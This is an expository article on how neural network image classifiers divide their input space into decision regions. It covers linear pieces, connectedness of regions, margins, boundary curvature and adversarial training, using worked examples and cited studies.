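# How neural networks draw the boundaries of categories, and how those boundaries extend beyond the training data

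## Categories, decision regions and boundaries

A neural network classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of categories. Engineers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure tunes them on labeled examples. The finished formula assigns a category to every input in the same format as the examples, however strange, so it divides the whole space of possible inputs among the categories. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, say that the borders between categories describe a classifier entirely.

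### From an image to a score

An image can be treated as a point in space because a computer stores it as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 30,000 numbers in total (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 30,000 numbers fix a point in a space with 30,000 axes, called the input space. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 grey pixels with 256 brightness levels each, so about 10^1,888 different images of that format are possible, while the collection contains 60,000 for training.

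A network computes its answer in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x, forms weighted sums of them, adds an offset to each sum and passes the results through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. In symbols the layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where the weights W and the offsets b are parameters. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and they too mark a point in a space, with one axis for each unit of the layer. (On each of many pieces of the input space, a network of ReLU units reduces to a single linear formula.)

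Hanada gives a simple example of what hidden layers, the layers between input and output, are good for. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) stand for dogs, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) for cats. No straight line separates the two kinds. A hidden layer with two units, for instance h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), maps both cats to the same activation point, (1, 0), and the dogs to (0, 0) and (2, 1). A straight line can separate these activation points, and the rule "cat if h1 − 2·h2 exceeds 0.5" classifies all four animals correctly. In the input space, this rule assigns the label "cat" to the entire band where x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which extends infinitely in both directions even though the example contains only two cats.

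When Hanada trained a network of this shape from random starting weights, only about one attempt in three or four gave a good result. A network's shape allows far more boundaries than are useful. According to Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, a network with even one hidden layer can approximate any function under mild assumptions, so the boundary it draws must depend mostly on training.

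The last layer produces one raw score for each category, the logit. Write f_i(x) for the logit of category i at input x. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f_1) + exp(f_2) + … + exp(f_m)), for m categories.

Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The classifier's label is the category with the highest score, and its confidence is usually defined as the probability of that category, as in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026). A calibrated classifier is correct on about nine in ten of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9, but a classifier that isn't calibrated can have high confidence without a high chance of being right.

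### Regions, boundaries and margins

The decision region of a category is the set of all inputs to which the classifier gives that category's label. Paiton and colleagues write the pairwise boundary between categories i and j as

B_ij = {x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)},

the set of inputs at which the two logits are equal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, had used the same definition. Such a boundary normally has one dimension fewer than the space around it. In a plane it is a line or curve; among 100-by-100 colour pictures it is a surface of 29,999 dimensions, which nobody can picture, though the algebra stays the same.

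For example, a network with two inputs, two categories and no hidden layer could have the logits f1 = 2x1 + x2 and f2 = x1 + 3x2. The two logits are equal where x1 = 2·x2, so the boundary is a straight line through the origin. The network assigns points to category 1 where x1 is larger than 2·x2, and to category 2 on the other side.

| Input (x1, x2) | f1 | f2 | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
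| (4, 1) | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 5 | tie | 0.50 |
| (1, 3) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.99 |
| (−3, 0) | −6 | −3 | 2 | 0.95 |

At (4, 1) the logits differ by 2, and softmax gives the higher-scoring category a probability of exp(9) / (exp(9) + exp(7)), or about 0.88. In the last row both scores are negative, but the input is still assigned to the category with the higher score, −3 rather than −6.

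The nearest point on the line to (4, 1) is (3.6, 1.8), where both logits equal 9. The distance between the two points, 2/√5 or about 0.89, is the margin. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) defines the margin as the length of the smallest displacement that produces a tie, measured either in the input space or among the activations of a hidden layer. Some authors use the same word for the difference between the scores, which is 2 here. Multiplying all the weights by ten would raise that difference to 20 without changing the line or the distance to it.

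With three or more categories, a tie between two of them is on the decision boundary only if no other category scores higher. Suppose a third category had the constant score 12. At (3.6, 1.8) the first two would still tie at 9, so B_12 would still pass through that point, but the label would be 3 on both sides of the line. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) therefore counts only ties for the highest score as the active boundary, and "decision boundary" has that meaning from here on. Confidence on this boundary can never exceed 0.5. The highest-score rule doesn't pick a single label there, so *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) draws one of the tied labels at random.

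Apart from such ties, every possible input gets a label, because the procedure has no step for rejecting one. Any list of 784 numbers yields ten digit scores, one of them the highest, and softmax divides all the probability among the ten digits, leaving none for "not a digit". In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, started from random pixels, and repeatedly mutated the images, keeping those with the highest scores. In fewer than 50 rounds, they had images for every digit that looked like static to a person but that the classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence. Adding a category for such images and retraining did not solve the problem for digit classifiers, because a new search found more images that fooled them.

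The problem also affects networks newer than those of 2014. Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, applied a different search method to two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. One transformer classified 99.8% of held-back digits correctly, but for each of the ten digits, the researchers still found random-looking images that it gave at least a 0.9 probability of being that digit. Both teams searched specifically for such images, so their results show that every digit's region extends into the static, but not how much of the static gets a confident label.

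### Training and the source of the examples

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss on (4, 1) is 0.13 if the correct label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 2. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average loss over the examples, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this average.

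Under the second possibility, one step of size 0.1 on that single example moves the weights of f1 from (2, 1) to about (1.65, 0.91), and those of f2 from (1, 3) to about (1.35, 3.09). The scores at (4, 1) become roughly 7.5 and 8.5, so the label is now correct. The step also moves the boundary from x1 = 2·x2 to about x1 = 7.4·x2, which changes the label of every point between the two lines, including (400, 100), hundreds of units from the only example.

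The training distribution is the probability distribution over pairs of input and label from which the training examples are drawn. Low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will classify new inputs correctly, because the network could have memorised the examples. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples from the same distribution as a test set and count the network's errors on them. A low error count is evidence that the network will do well on new inputs from that distribution.

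An out-of-distribution input is one that the source would produce rarely or never, such as a photograph of a shoe for a digit classifier. Researchers also apply the term to whole datasets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. This includes the milder case in which new kinds of input appear but the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the logits and hidden features of an ordinary classifier are often unsuitable for detecting inputs from new categories, which fits with how softmax handles static.

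### The learned boundary, the best boundary and the intended one

So far, "the boundary" has meant the boundary that a trained network has learned. This learned boundary is easy to confuse with two others.

The Bayes classifier always picks the most probable label for an input, based on how often the source actually attaches each label to that input. No other rule makes fewer errors on that source, but its error rate, the Bayes error, can be well above zero. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) tests a network on two equally common bell-shaped clouds of points, each with a spread of one unit and with centres one unit apart. The best boundary runs halfway between the centres, but the clouds overlap so much that it still gives the wrong label about 31% of the time. The network, trained on samples from the clouds, came very close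 to that error rate.

This success has some basis in theory. Panahi and colleagues prove that minimising cross-entropy recovers the true probabilities exactly if training reaches the lowest possible loss over the entire source and the network can represent those probabilities. Real training uses a finite sample from a source whose probabilities nobody knows, so *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) treats the Bayes classifier as something to approach as the number of examples grows. Even the Bayes error is hard to estimate. One method averages the uncertainty in labels from several people, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports a case in which the resulting estimate of the lowest achievable error was higher than the error of an existing vision transformer. That estimate must be wrong,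 probably because the spread of the human labels doesn't match the true probabilities.

The Bayes classifier is "best" only on inputs that the source produces. Two rules that agree on all of these inputs have the same error rate, even if they disagree everywhere else, so the probabilities give no reason to prefer either. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes that a Bayes classifier can match the true categories wherever data occur and still misclassify inputs just outside that region.

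The intended boundary is the one people have in mind when they name the categories. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to classify by position. A rule based on position and a rule based on shape both make no errors on the training distribution, so both meet the standard of the Bayes classifier, and the preference for shape came only from the people who set the task.

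People also disagree among themselves about where a category ends. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 digit images at or near the boundaries of networks and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 participants. The participants' answers varied for more than half of the images. The correlation between their uncertainty and that of VGG, a widely used network, was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after VGG was trained further on human answers. The initial correlation may have been low partly because the researchers had designed all the images to be doubtful or disputed for a network. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a highly confident classifier is not calibrated in any meaningful sense where annotators split evenly, even if its label agrees with the majority.

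Training compares the learned boundary with the other two only at the labelled examples. Each label records what somebody intended for one input, and the mix of labels among similar inputs gives some evidence about the true probabilities. The loss has a term for each of these examples and none for any other point, so elsewhere the position of the boundary depends on the form of the network, its starting weights and the training procedure. A test set adds more points to check, but they come from the same source as the training examples. In the star and moon experiment, position and shape gave the same answer at every test point.

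## How a network divides its input space, and whether each category stays in one piece

Each unit in the first hidden layer of a ReLU network makes a straight cut through the input space, consisting of the inputs for which the unit's weighted sum and offset add up to zero. The cut is a point if the input space has one dimension, a line if it has two, and a flat surface of 783 dimensions for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The unit is off and outputs zero on one side of the cut, while on the other side it is on and its output grows in proportion to the distance from the cut.

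### Linear pieces

Each unit in a layer divides a two-dimensional input space along a line. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point, three units divide the space into 7 areas, and m units divide it into 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2. No unit switches on or off within an area, so the layer computes one linear formula there.

A unit in the second layer forms a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Within any one of the seven areas, this sum is again a linear formula of the inputs, so the new unit's cut is straight there. Where the cut meets a first-layer line, that line's unit switches on or off, which changes the formula and bends the cut. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a second-layer cut that bends all the way round into a ring. The ring passes through six of the seven areas and splits each in two, making 13 areas.

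Each area is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Later layers make cuts that bend overall but are straight within each existing area, and a straight cut divides a convex area into two convex parts, so the areas remain convex. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves this for any depth. It also notes that neighbouring areas can share the same formula, for instance if every unit of a later layer is off in both, and that the merged area need not be convex. This is uncommon with typical weights. Here, "linear piece" means an area in which no unit switches on or off.

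Gaines and Bi prove that the average number of neighbours per piece is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. This limit on the average is four for a network with two inputs and 1,568 for one that takes MNIST digits. In their experiments, pieces that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than pieces that didn't.

### From pieces to decision regions

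Within a piece, every logit is a linear function of the input, so the inputs where two logits tie form a flat surface. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) uses the pieces to derive a formula for the whole decision boundary, which consists of flat parts, each confined to one piece. The part of a piece where a given category has the highest logit is also convex, because only straight cuts enclose it. A decision region is therefore a union of convex parts, at most one from each piece, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that these parts touch.

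A network with one input and two hidden units already shows this. Let

score = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) − 0.5,

and let the label be positive where the score is above zero.

| Linear piece | Units that are on | Score | Where the label is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below −1 | second | −x − 1.5 | x below −1.5 |
| x from −1 to 1 | none | −0.5 | nowhere |
| x above 1 | first | x − 1.5 | x above 1.5 |

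The positive category occupies two separate regions, and any path from −2 to 2 must cross the negative region between them. The negative region is a single interval that contains the whole middle piece and part of each outer piece.

Each piece contributes at most one convex part to a category, so a category can't have more separate regions than the network has pieces.

### How many pieces there could be, and how many there are

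Each unit is either on or off, so a network with N units divides its input space into at most 2^N pieces. In 2014, Guido Montúfar and colleagues constructed deep networks in which the number of pieces grows polynomially with the width of the layers but exponentially with depth. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates this construction.

Folding is one way to achieve such growth. Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. The next layer then receives the same values from both halves of the interval, so whatever it computes appears twice, once in mirror image. Each further fold doubles the number of copies. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a network by Matus Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 units. With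 64 units, it has more than a million teeth. If a classifier gave the positive label wherever the sawtooth exceeded half its height, it would split the positive category into more than a million separate intervals.

But when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to these weights and offsets, the sawtooth lost most of its structure. They also proved that in ordinary networks with random starting weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, regardless of depth. They argue that a unit adds a cut only where its weighted sum crosses one particular level. To cross that level many times, the sum would have to swing repeatedly over a wide range, or the offset would have to match small swings precisely. Both are rare with random weights, so a typical unit adds a roughly constant number of cuts instead of multiplying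 the number already there.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a straight line crosses at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) pieces in a network whose L hidden layers have n₁ to n_L units. For three layers of 32 units, the limit is 33³, or 35,937. In a network of this shape trained on MNIST, Hanin and Rolnick found roughly 96 pieces along lines through the origin and a digit, about one for each unit. The same limit means that a function with 1,000 linear segments needs at least 999 units in one hidden layer, but it allows as few as 27 spread over three layers.

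Training changed the number of pieces only modestly in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. Along a line, the number fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value. For two-dimensional inputs, theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 pieces for the same three layers of 32 units. Hanin and Rolnick trained such a network to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task that should favour having many pieces. The number of pieces rose as the network memorised more points, but only by a small factor, and training failed with the largest number of points.

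Qi and colleagues made tasks of this kind harder by adding more randomly labelled points, then listed every piece in a bounded area for small networks. The networks trained on harder tasks had markedly fewer pieces, and in the hardest cases they often failed to form useful boundaries. Harder tasks don't always reduce the number of pieces. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) trained two identical networks to represent outlines, and the one given the more convoluted outline had much finer pieces. Difficulty seems to increase the number of pieces as long as training succeeds, and to reduce it once training fails.

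Even the number of pieces a network actually has can overstate how much its formula varies. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence from 2022 that many pieces of trained networks have formulas very similar to those of neighboring pieces.

The low counts come from lines and planes, and a whole image space can contain far more pieces. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an average-case limit of order 2^N for a network with N units and at least as many inputs. With one hidden layer of 96 units and 784 inputs, typical weights produce all 2^96 pieces, or about 8 × 10^28. An MNIST classifier therefore has enough pieces to split each of its ten digit categories into disconnected parts, but only a direct test can show whether it does.

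### Exact pictures of the pieces

Humayun and colleagues wrote SplineCam, a program that computes the pieces exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The user chooses a polygon on the slice, for example one around three images. The program cuts the polygon along the lines of the first-layer units and works out the network's linear formula on each piece up to that layer. Because these formulas are linear, the second layer's cuts are straight lines within each piece, so the program can cut again, and it repeats this for every layer. Finally, it finds the decision boundary by computing the lines where two logits are equal.

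The program doesn't overlook small pieces, because it solves for the lines instead of testing sample points. It took 134 seconds to find 132,000 pieces for a network with one hidden layer and about 8 million parameters, and around seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces for a version of VGG with 138 million parameters. The average piece had about four edges, in line with the limit that Gaines and Bi later proved. The method works only for networks whose activation functions are made of straight segments, such as ReLU.

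SplineCam can also produce images that lie exactly on a boundary. Images on the boundary between tops and trousers in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, combined features of both garments. Some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 in MNIST were clearly 3s, so the learned boundary was some distance from where a person would put it.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, used the program to compare training methods. On a slice near three MNIST digits, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 pieces and an accuracy of 88%. A network trained with SimCLR, which learns without labels by giving similar activations to altered copies of the same picture, had 4,297 pieces and an accuracy of 84%. On Fashion-MNIST, the counts were 78,178 and 8,080, with accuracies of 80% and 76%. The classifier there had nearly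 ten times as many pieces but was only four percentage points more accurate, so the number of pieces is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Paths between images with the same label

A region is connected if a continuous path joins any two of its points without leaving it. Fawzi and colleagues tested whether each category's region is connected in CaffeNet, an early image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

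Their search starts with two inputs with the same label and takes the point halfway between them. If the network gives this midpoint a different label, the search moves it by the smallest displacement it can find that restores the shared label. It then checks sample points along the two straight segments that join the midpoint to the endpoints. If all of them have that label, the path is complete. Otherwise the search repeats the procedure on each segment until every segment passes.

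The researchers ran the search on 1,000 pairs for each of these choices of endpoints:

- two photographs to which the network gave the same label
- a photograph and an adversarial example, here a picture from another category with a small change that gives it the photograph's label
- a photograph and an image of random noise, changed in the same way

The search found a path for every pair, and the paths were close to straight. The noise images make this result more persuasive. If a category consisted of small, separate regions scattered across the input space, slightly changing random noise would presumably often produce an image in one of them, and no path within the category would connect that image to the photograph.

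A successful search is good evidence that its two endpoints are connected, although the path could leave the region between the points checked. It is weaker evidence that the whole region is connected. Even with no failures in 1,000 random pairs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and the searches would miss a separate piece so small that no endpoint landed in it. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 proof by Quynh Nguyen, Mahesh Mukkamala and Matthias Hein that decision regions are connected if the network's shape, in particular its width, meets certain conditions. The one-input example shows that some such restriction is necessary.

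Connected regions can still have complicated shapes. Fawzi and colleagues mixed images with the same label by taking random weighted averages of their pixels. A mixture of two images kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. A convex region would contain every one of these mixtures, so the regions of CaffeNet are connected, as far as the search could tell, but not convex. (Hidden layers may arrange the same categories quite differently.)

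### Paths that keep the confidence high

With 1,000 categories, having the highest score is a weak requirement, since the highest probability can still be low. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths through input space along which the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.001, which corresponds to a confidence above 99.9%. The term "mode connectivity" comes from earlier work on parameter space, where researchers found that paths of low loss often join separately trained networks.

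Vrabel and colleagues used GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. They took two photographs that the network classified with near certainty and computed the loss at 1,000 points on the straight line between them. The line usually crossed a barrier, a stretch of high loss. They adjusted the pixels of the point with the highest loss to reduce its loss, keeping it close to where it started and in the flat surface at right angles to the line. The result was almost indistinguishable from the image before adjustment, with changes of between 1% and 5% of the maximum pixel value. A path from one photograph to the other that bent once, at the adjusted image, had low loss nearly everywhere, and repeating the procedure could remove any smaller barriers.

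Barriers were much higher when one endpoint was an adversarial example. Along the straight lines between 5,000 pairs of photographs, the loss peaked at a median of 1.79, and the median rise above the worse endpoint was 0.47. For 5,000 pairs of a photograph and an adversarial example, these medians were 5.99 and 5.30. Vrabel and colleagues could still find a low-loss path in such a case, but it needed more bends. An adversarial example can therefore belong to the same connected region as ordinary photographs of its new category, even when the loss rises sharply along the straight line between them.

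They also found a path of low loss in an untrained network. It had four straight segments and joined two artificial images that the researchers had optimised until the network assigned them to a chosen category with near certainty. This suggests that connectedness might come partly from high dimension and not only from learning. Their argument borrows from percolation theory, the study of when randomly open cells in a grid form a continuous route. A cell in a flat grid has four neighbours, while a cell in a grid that divides the space of 224-by-224 colour pictures into tiny cubes has 301,056. If each cell received one of 1,000 equally likely labels at random, about 300 of those neighbours would share its label, so dead ends would be rare.

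The weak point is the assumption that neighbouring cubes get their labels independently. Real networks give similar outputs to similar inputs, and Vrabel and colleagues themselves call the assumption unrealistic. They expect the correlation between neighbouring labels to make connections more likely, but present the result as a conjecture, and only for networks with random weights.

### Loops and holes

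A connected region can still surround a hole. Suppose a network has two inputs and the score

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(y − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 0.5.

The negative category occupies an octagon around the origin, and the positive category occupies everything outside it. Any two positive points can be joined by a path that stays in the positive region, but a loop around the octagon cannot shrink to a point without crossing it. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region, or equivalently, if it is connected and every loop is the rim of a disk-shaped surface inside the region.

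Adding a third input z can remove the hole, but only if the score depends on z. If the score also contains the term ReLU(z − 1), it is at least 0.5 everywhere at height z = 2, and a surface can close over the top of the octagon like a dome. If the network ignores z, the hole continues through every height as a column, and no surface can close over it.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, extended the path experiment to loops. They joined four images with the same label in a ring, using the path search of Fawzi and colleagues. They then stretched a four-sided patch across the ring and checked the labels at a grid of points on it. If the check failed, the program divided the patch into four and moved any new interior corner with the wrong label back into the region. It repeated this until every patch either passed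 the grid check or was smaller than a fixed resolution and had four correctly labelled corners. A loop counted as filled if this happened within 14 levels of division, and as unresolved otherwise.

The experiment tested six ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers, on 1,000 loops each, one for every category. The program filled all 6,000 loops and never needed more than ten levels of division. Depending on the classifier, between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops needed no division, and the average number of patches ranged from about 4,500 to about 24,000.

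They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures in 100 categories. The program filled all 2,000 loops for two trained networks. An untrained network gave all 10,000 test pictures the same label, so the researchers subtracted each logit's average over those pictures to make a comparison possible. After this adjustment, the program filled 877 of 1,520 loops for two untrained networks. On average, 82% of the sampled points on the first patch had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the adjusted untrained ones.

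This is a large difference, but it can't be attributed to training alone, because the adjustment creates new decision regions. The 643 unresolved loops don't prove that there are holes, because the program may have run out of levels in a region with a very intricate shape.

To test whether the program could detect a real hole, Swaminathan and Akgün built an artificial classifier with a region that was ring-shaped in two of its 3,072 inputs and didn't depend on the others. They measured distance so that changing every colour value by one brightness level counted as 1, and set the resolution to 0.5. A loop around the hole remained unresolved when the hole's radius was 12, 4, 1 or 0.5. When the radius was 0.25 or less, the program wrongly reported the loop as filled. A loop that didn't go around the hole passed immediately every time.

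The resolution of half a brightness level is an average over all the values in a picture, so a hole that is wide in only one value would be easy to miss. In an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, changing a single value by about 190 of the 255 possible levels still gives a distance below 0.5. Surfaces that the program accepted can also still have holes. When the researchers re-examined two filled surfaces on a denser grid, they found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all in patches that the program had accepted because they were small.

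The choice of loops also limits the result. Each ImageNet loop went through the first four suitable images that the classifier assigned to a category, so the 6,000 loops cover the area around ordinary photographs rather than a random sample of the regions, which also extend into noise and other unfamiliar inputs.

### Why a slice can show fragments

Pictures of decision regions usually show a two-dimensional slice, and in such pictures a category often appears as several islands. These islands may belong to the same connected region. Take the one-input example again and add a second input y:

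score = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(y − 1) − 0.5.

The positive region is now U-shaped. Its two arms lie to the left of x = −1.5 and to the right of x = 1.5, and they join above y = 1.5, where the score is positive for every x. On the line y = 0 the last ReLU is off, so the score is the same as in the one-input network and is positive on two separate stretches. Someone who saw only this line would conclude that the category was in two pieces, because any path between the arms leaves the line.

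Li and colleagues count such fragments. In the simplest version of their method, they draw a straight line between two random training images, record the network's label at points along it, and count the stretches where the label stays constant. The region count is the average over many pairs. Unlike the number of linear pieces, it depends only on the labels, so two networks that assign the same labels have the same region count even if their weights differ.

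They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, and varied the step size of gradient descent, the number of examples per step, and the penalty on large weights. For each run they compared the number of regions with the generalisation gap, the difference between the error rates on the training examples and on held-out ones. The correlation was 0.98 within each of three network designs and 0.93 across all three. It was between 0.78 and 0.97 for nine designs on ImageNet, and between 0.84 and 0.99 when they counted regions in slices of two to five dimensions. Larger steps and fewer examples per step gave fewer regions and a smaller gap.

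The counts are low. After training, ResNet18, one of the designs, averaged about 3.3 stretches per line. Nine in ten random pairs of CIFAR-10 images come from different categories, so a line between correctly classified images must have about 1.9 stretches on average even if it never enters a third region. The typical line has only one or two more. These extra stretches are compatible with ten connected regions, since a line can leave a region and return to it, as y = 0 does in the U.

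These fragments are linked to the linear pieces. Along a straight line, a first-layer unit can switch on or off at most once, and if it does, it is active at exactly one end. Li and colleagues use this to show that, for a network with one hidden layer, the number of fragments is at most the number of units active at one end, plus the number active at the other, plus two. Under further assumptions about training, larger training steps lower the limit on the average number of active units and therefore on the number of fragments. However, this limit grows with the number of training examples, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

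The same training settings could affect both the number of fragments and the errors on new images, so the correlation doesn't show that fragments cause errors. In ResNet18, the correlation was −0.53 after 20 passes through the data and reached 0.98 only after 100, although the average region count barely changed, from 3.14 to 3.25. The relation also depends on the training method. With randomly cropped and mirrored pictures added to the training data, networks generalised better than those with the same region count trained without such pictures.

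## How close the boundary lies to real inputs, and how it curves

The path experiments showed that a region can stretch from one photograph to another, but not how close its edge runs to either of them. That distance is the margin, measured in the input space. For an image x and a change r, Fawzi and colleagues write it as

distance(x) = min ‖r‖ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

Here ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. The shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest walk to a straight road does.

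An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make the network label it differently. Nobody can find the smallest change exactly in a large network, so researchers use an attack, a search that follows the gradient of the scores toward another label. When an attack succeeds, the size of its change is an upper limit on the distance from the original image to the boundary. If it fails, the boundary may still be close, because a better attack might have worked.

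Real images can lie very close to the boundary. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, Paiton and colleagues changed the label a network assigned to 98 of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, using changes with a Euclidean length of at most 0.25. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a photograph, a change of that length shifts each value by about one brightness step out of 255.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training examples and then trains the network on the attacked copies with their original labels. Researchers score the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack they try, up to a fixed size. They often measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness levels.

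### How a boundary bends

A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, and a straight line has curvature 0. A boundary in a space of n dimensions can bend differently along each of n − 1 perpendicular directions. A saddle, for example, curves up lengthwise and down crosswise. The principal curvatures are the curvatures along the directions where the bending is most extreme.

Write F for the logit of the image's own category minus the logit of the rival category, so that F is zero on the boundary between them. Along a direction v of length 1 within the boundary, the curvature is

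κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖.

The gradient ∇F lists how fast F changes with each input value, and the matrix H lists how fast those rates change. With this sign convention, curvature is positive where the boundary curves around the input and negative where it curves away. For example, F = R² − ‖x‖² is zero on a sphere of radius R around an input at the origin. There, H is −2 times the identity matrix and the gradient has length 2R, so every principal curvature is 1/R.

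(A ReLU network's boundary bends only at the creases between its flat parts, so Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth function, the ELU, instead.)

Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of LeNet and NiN, two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. A few directions had strong positive or negative curvature, with a bias toward negative values.

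Different images shared many of the curved directions. The researchers extracted 200 common directions from 100 training images and found that, near images they had not used, the boundary curved much more along the leading common directions than along random ones. The 200 directions make up about 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions, so a random change has about a quarter of its length (√0.065) in them. Adversarial changes had 0.64 of their length there for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, while the difference between two random photographs had only about 0.10. Noise within these directions also changed many more labels than equally strong noise perpendicular to them.

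Researchers can use the bias toward negative curvature to detect adversarial examples. On average, the boundary bends away from an ordinary photograph but toward an adversarial example just across it. The sign of the average curvature separated the two kinds of image in 93% to 97% of cases for LeNet and NiN. With a well-chosen threshold, the method was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet. It got worse when the adversarial changes were two or five times as large, because it relies on the image lying very close to the boundary.

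The exact curvature values are less certain than this pattern. Paiton and colleagues tested a formula of the same form as Fawzi's on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, all the curvatures should be 0.1, but the formula was off by about 150,000. Its projection onto the boundary is correct only if the gradient has length 1. They concede that earlier studies may still have computed the right values in their own settings, and the corrected formula also gives a bias toward negative curvature for ordinary networks.

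### Fifty perpendicular directions around a photograph

A single nearest point doesn't show whether the boundary is close in one direction or in many. Paiton and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that changed its label, then for the next smallest, requiring each new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to a total of 50. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each category, all classified correctly by every network they studied. The table shows how many of these images changed label within a given distance along the first and tenth directions. Both networks use the ResNet-50 architecture, and the adversarial training used changes of length up to 0.5.

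| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training moved the boundary several times further away but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.25% to 90.83%. In both networks, the boundary was only slightly further away along the tenth direction than along the first.

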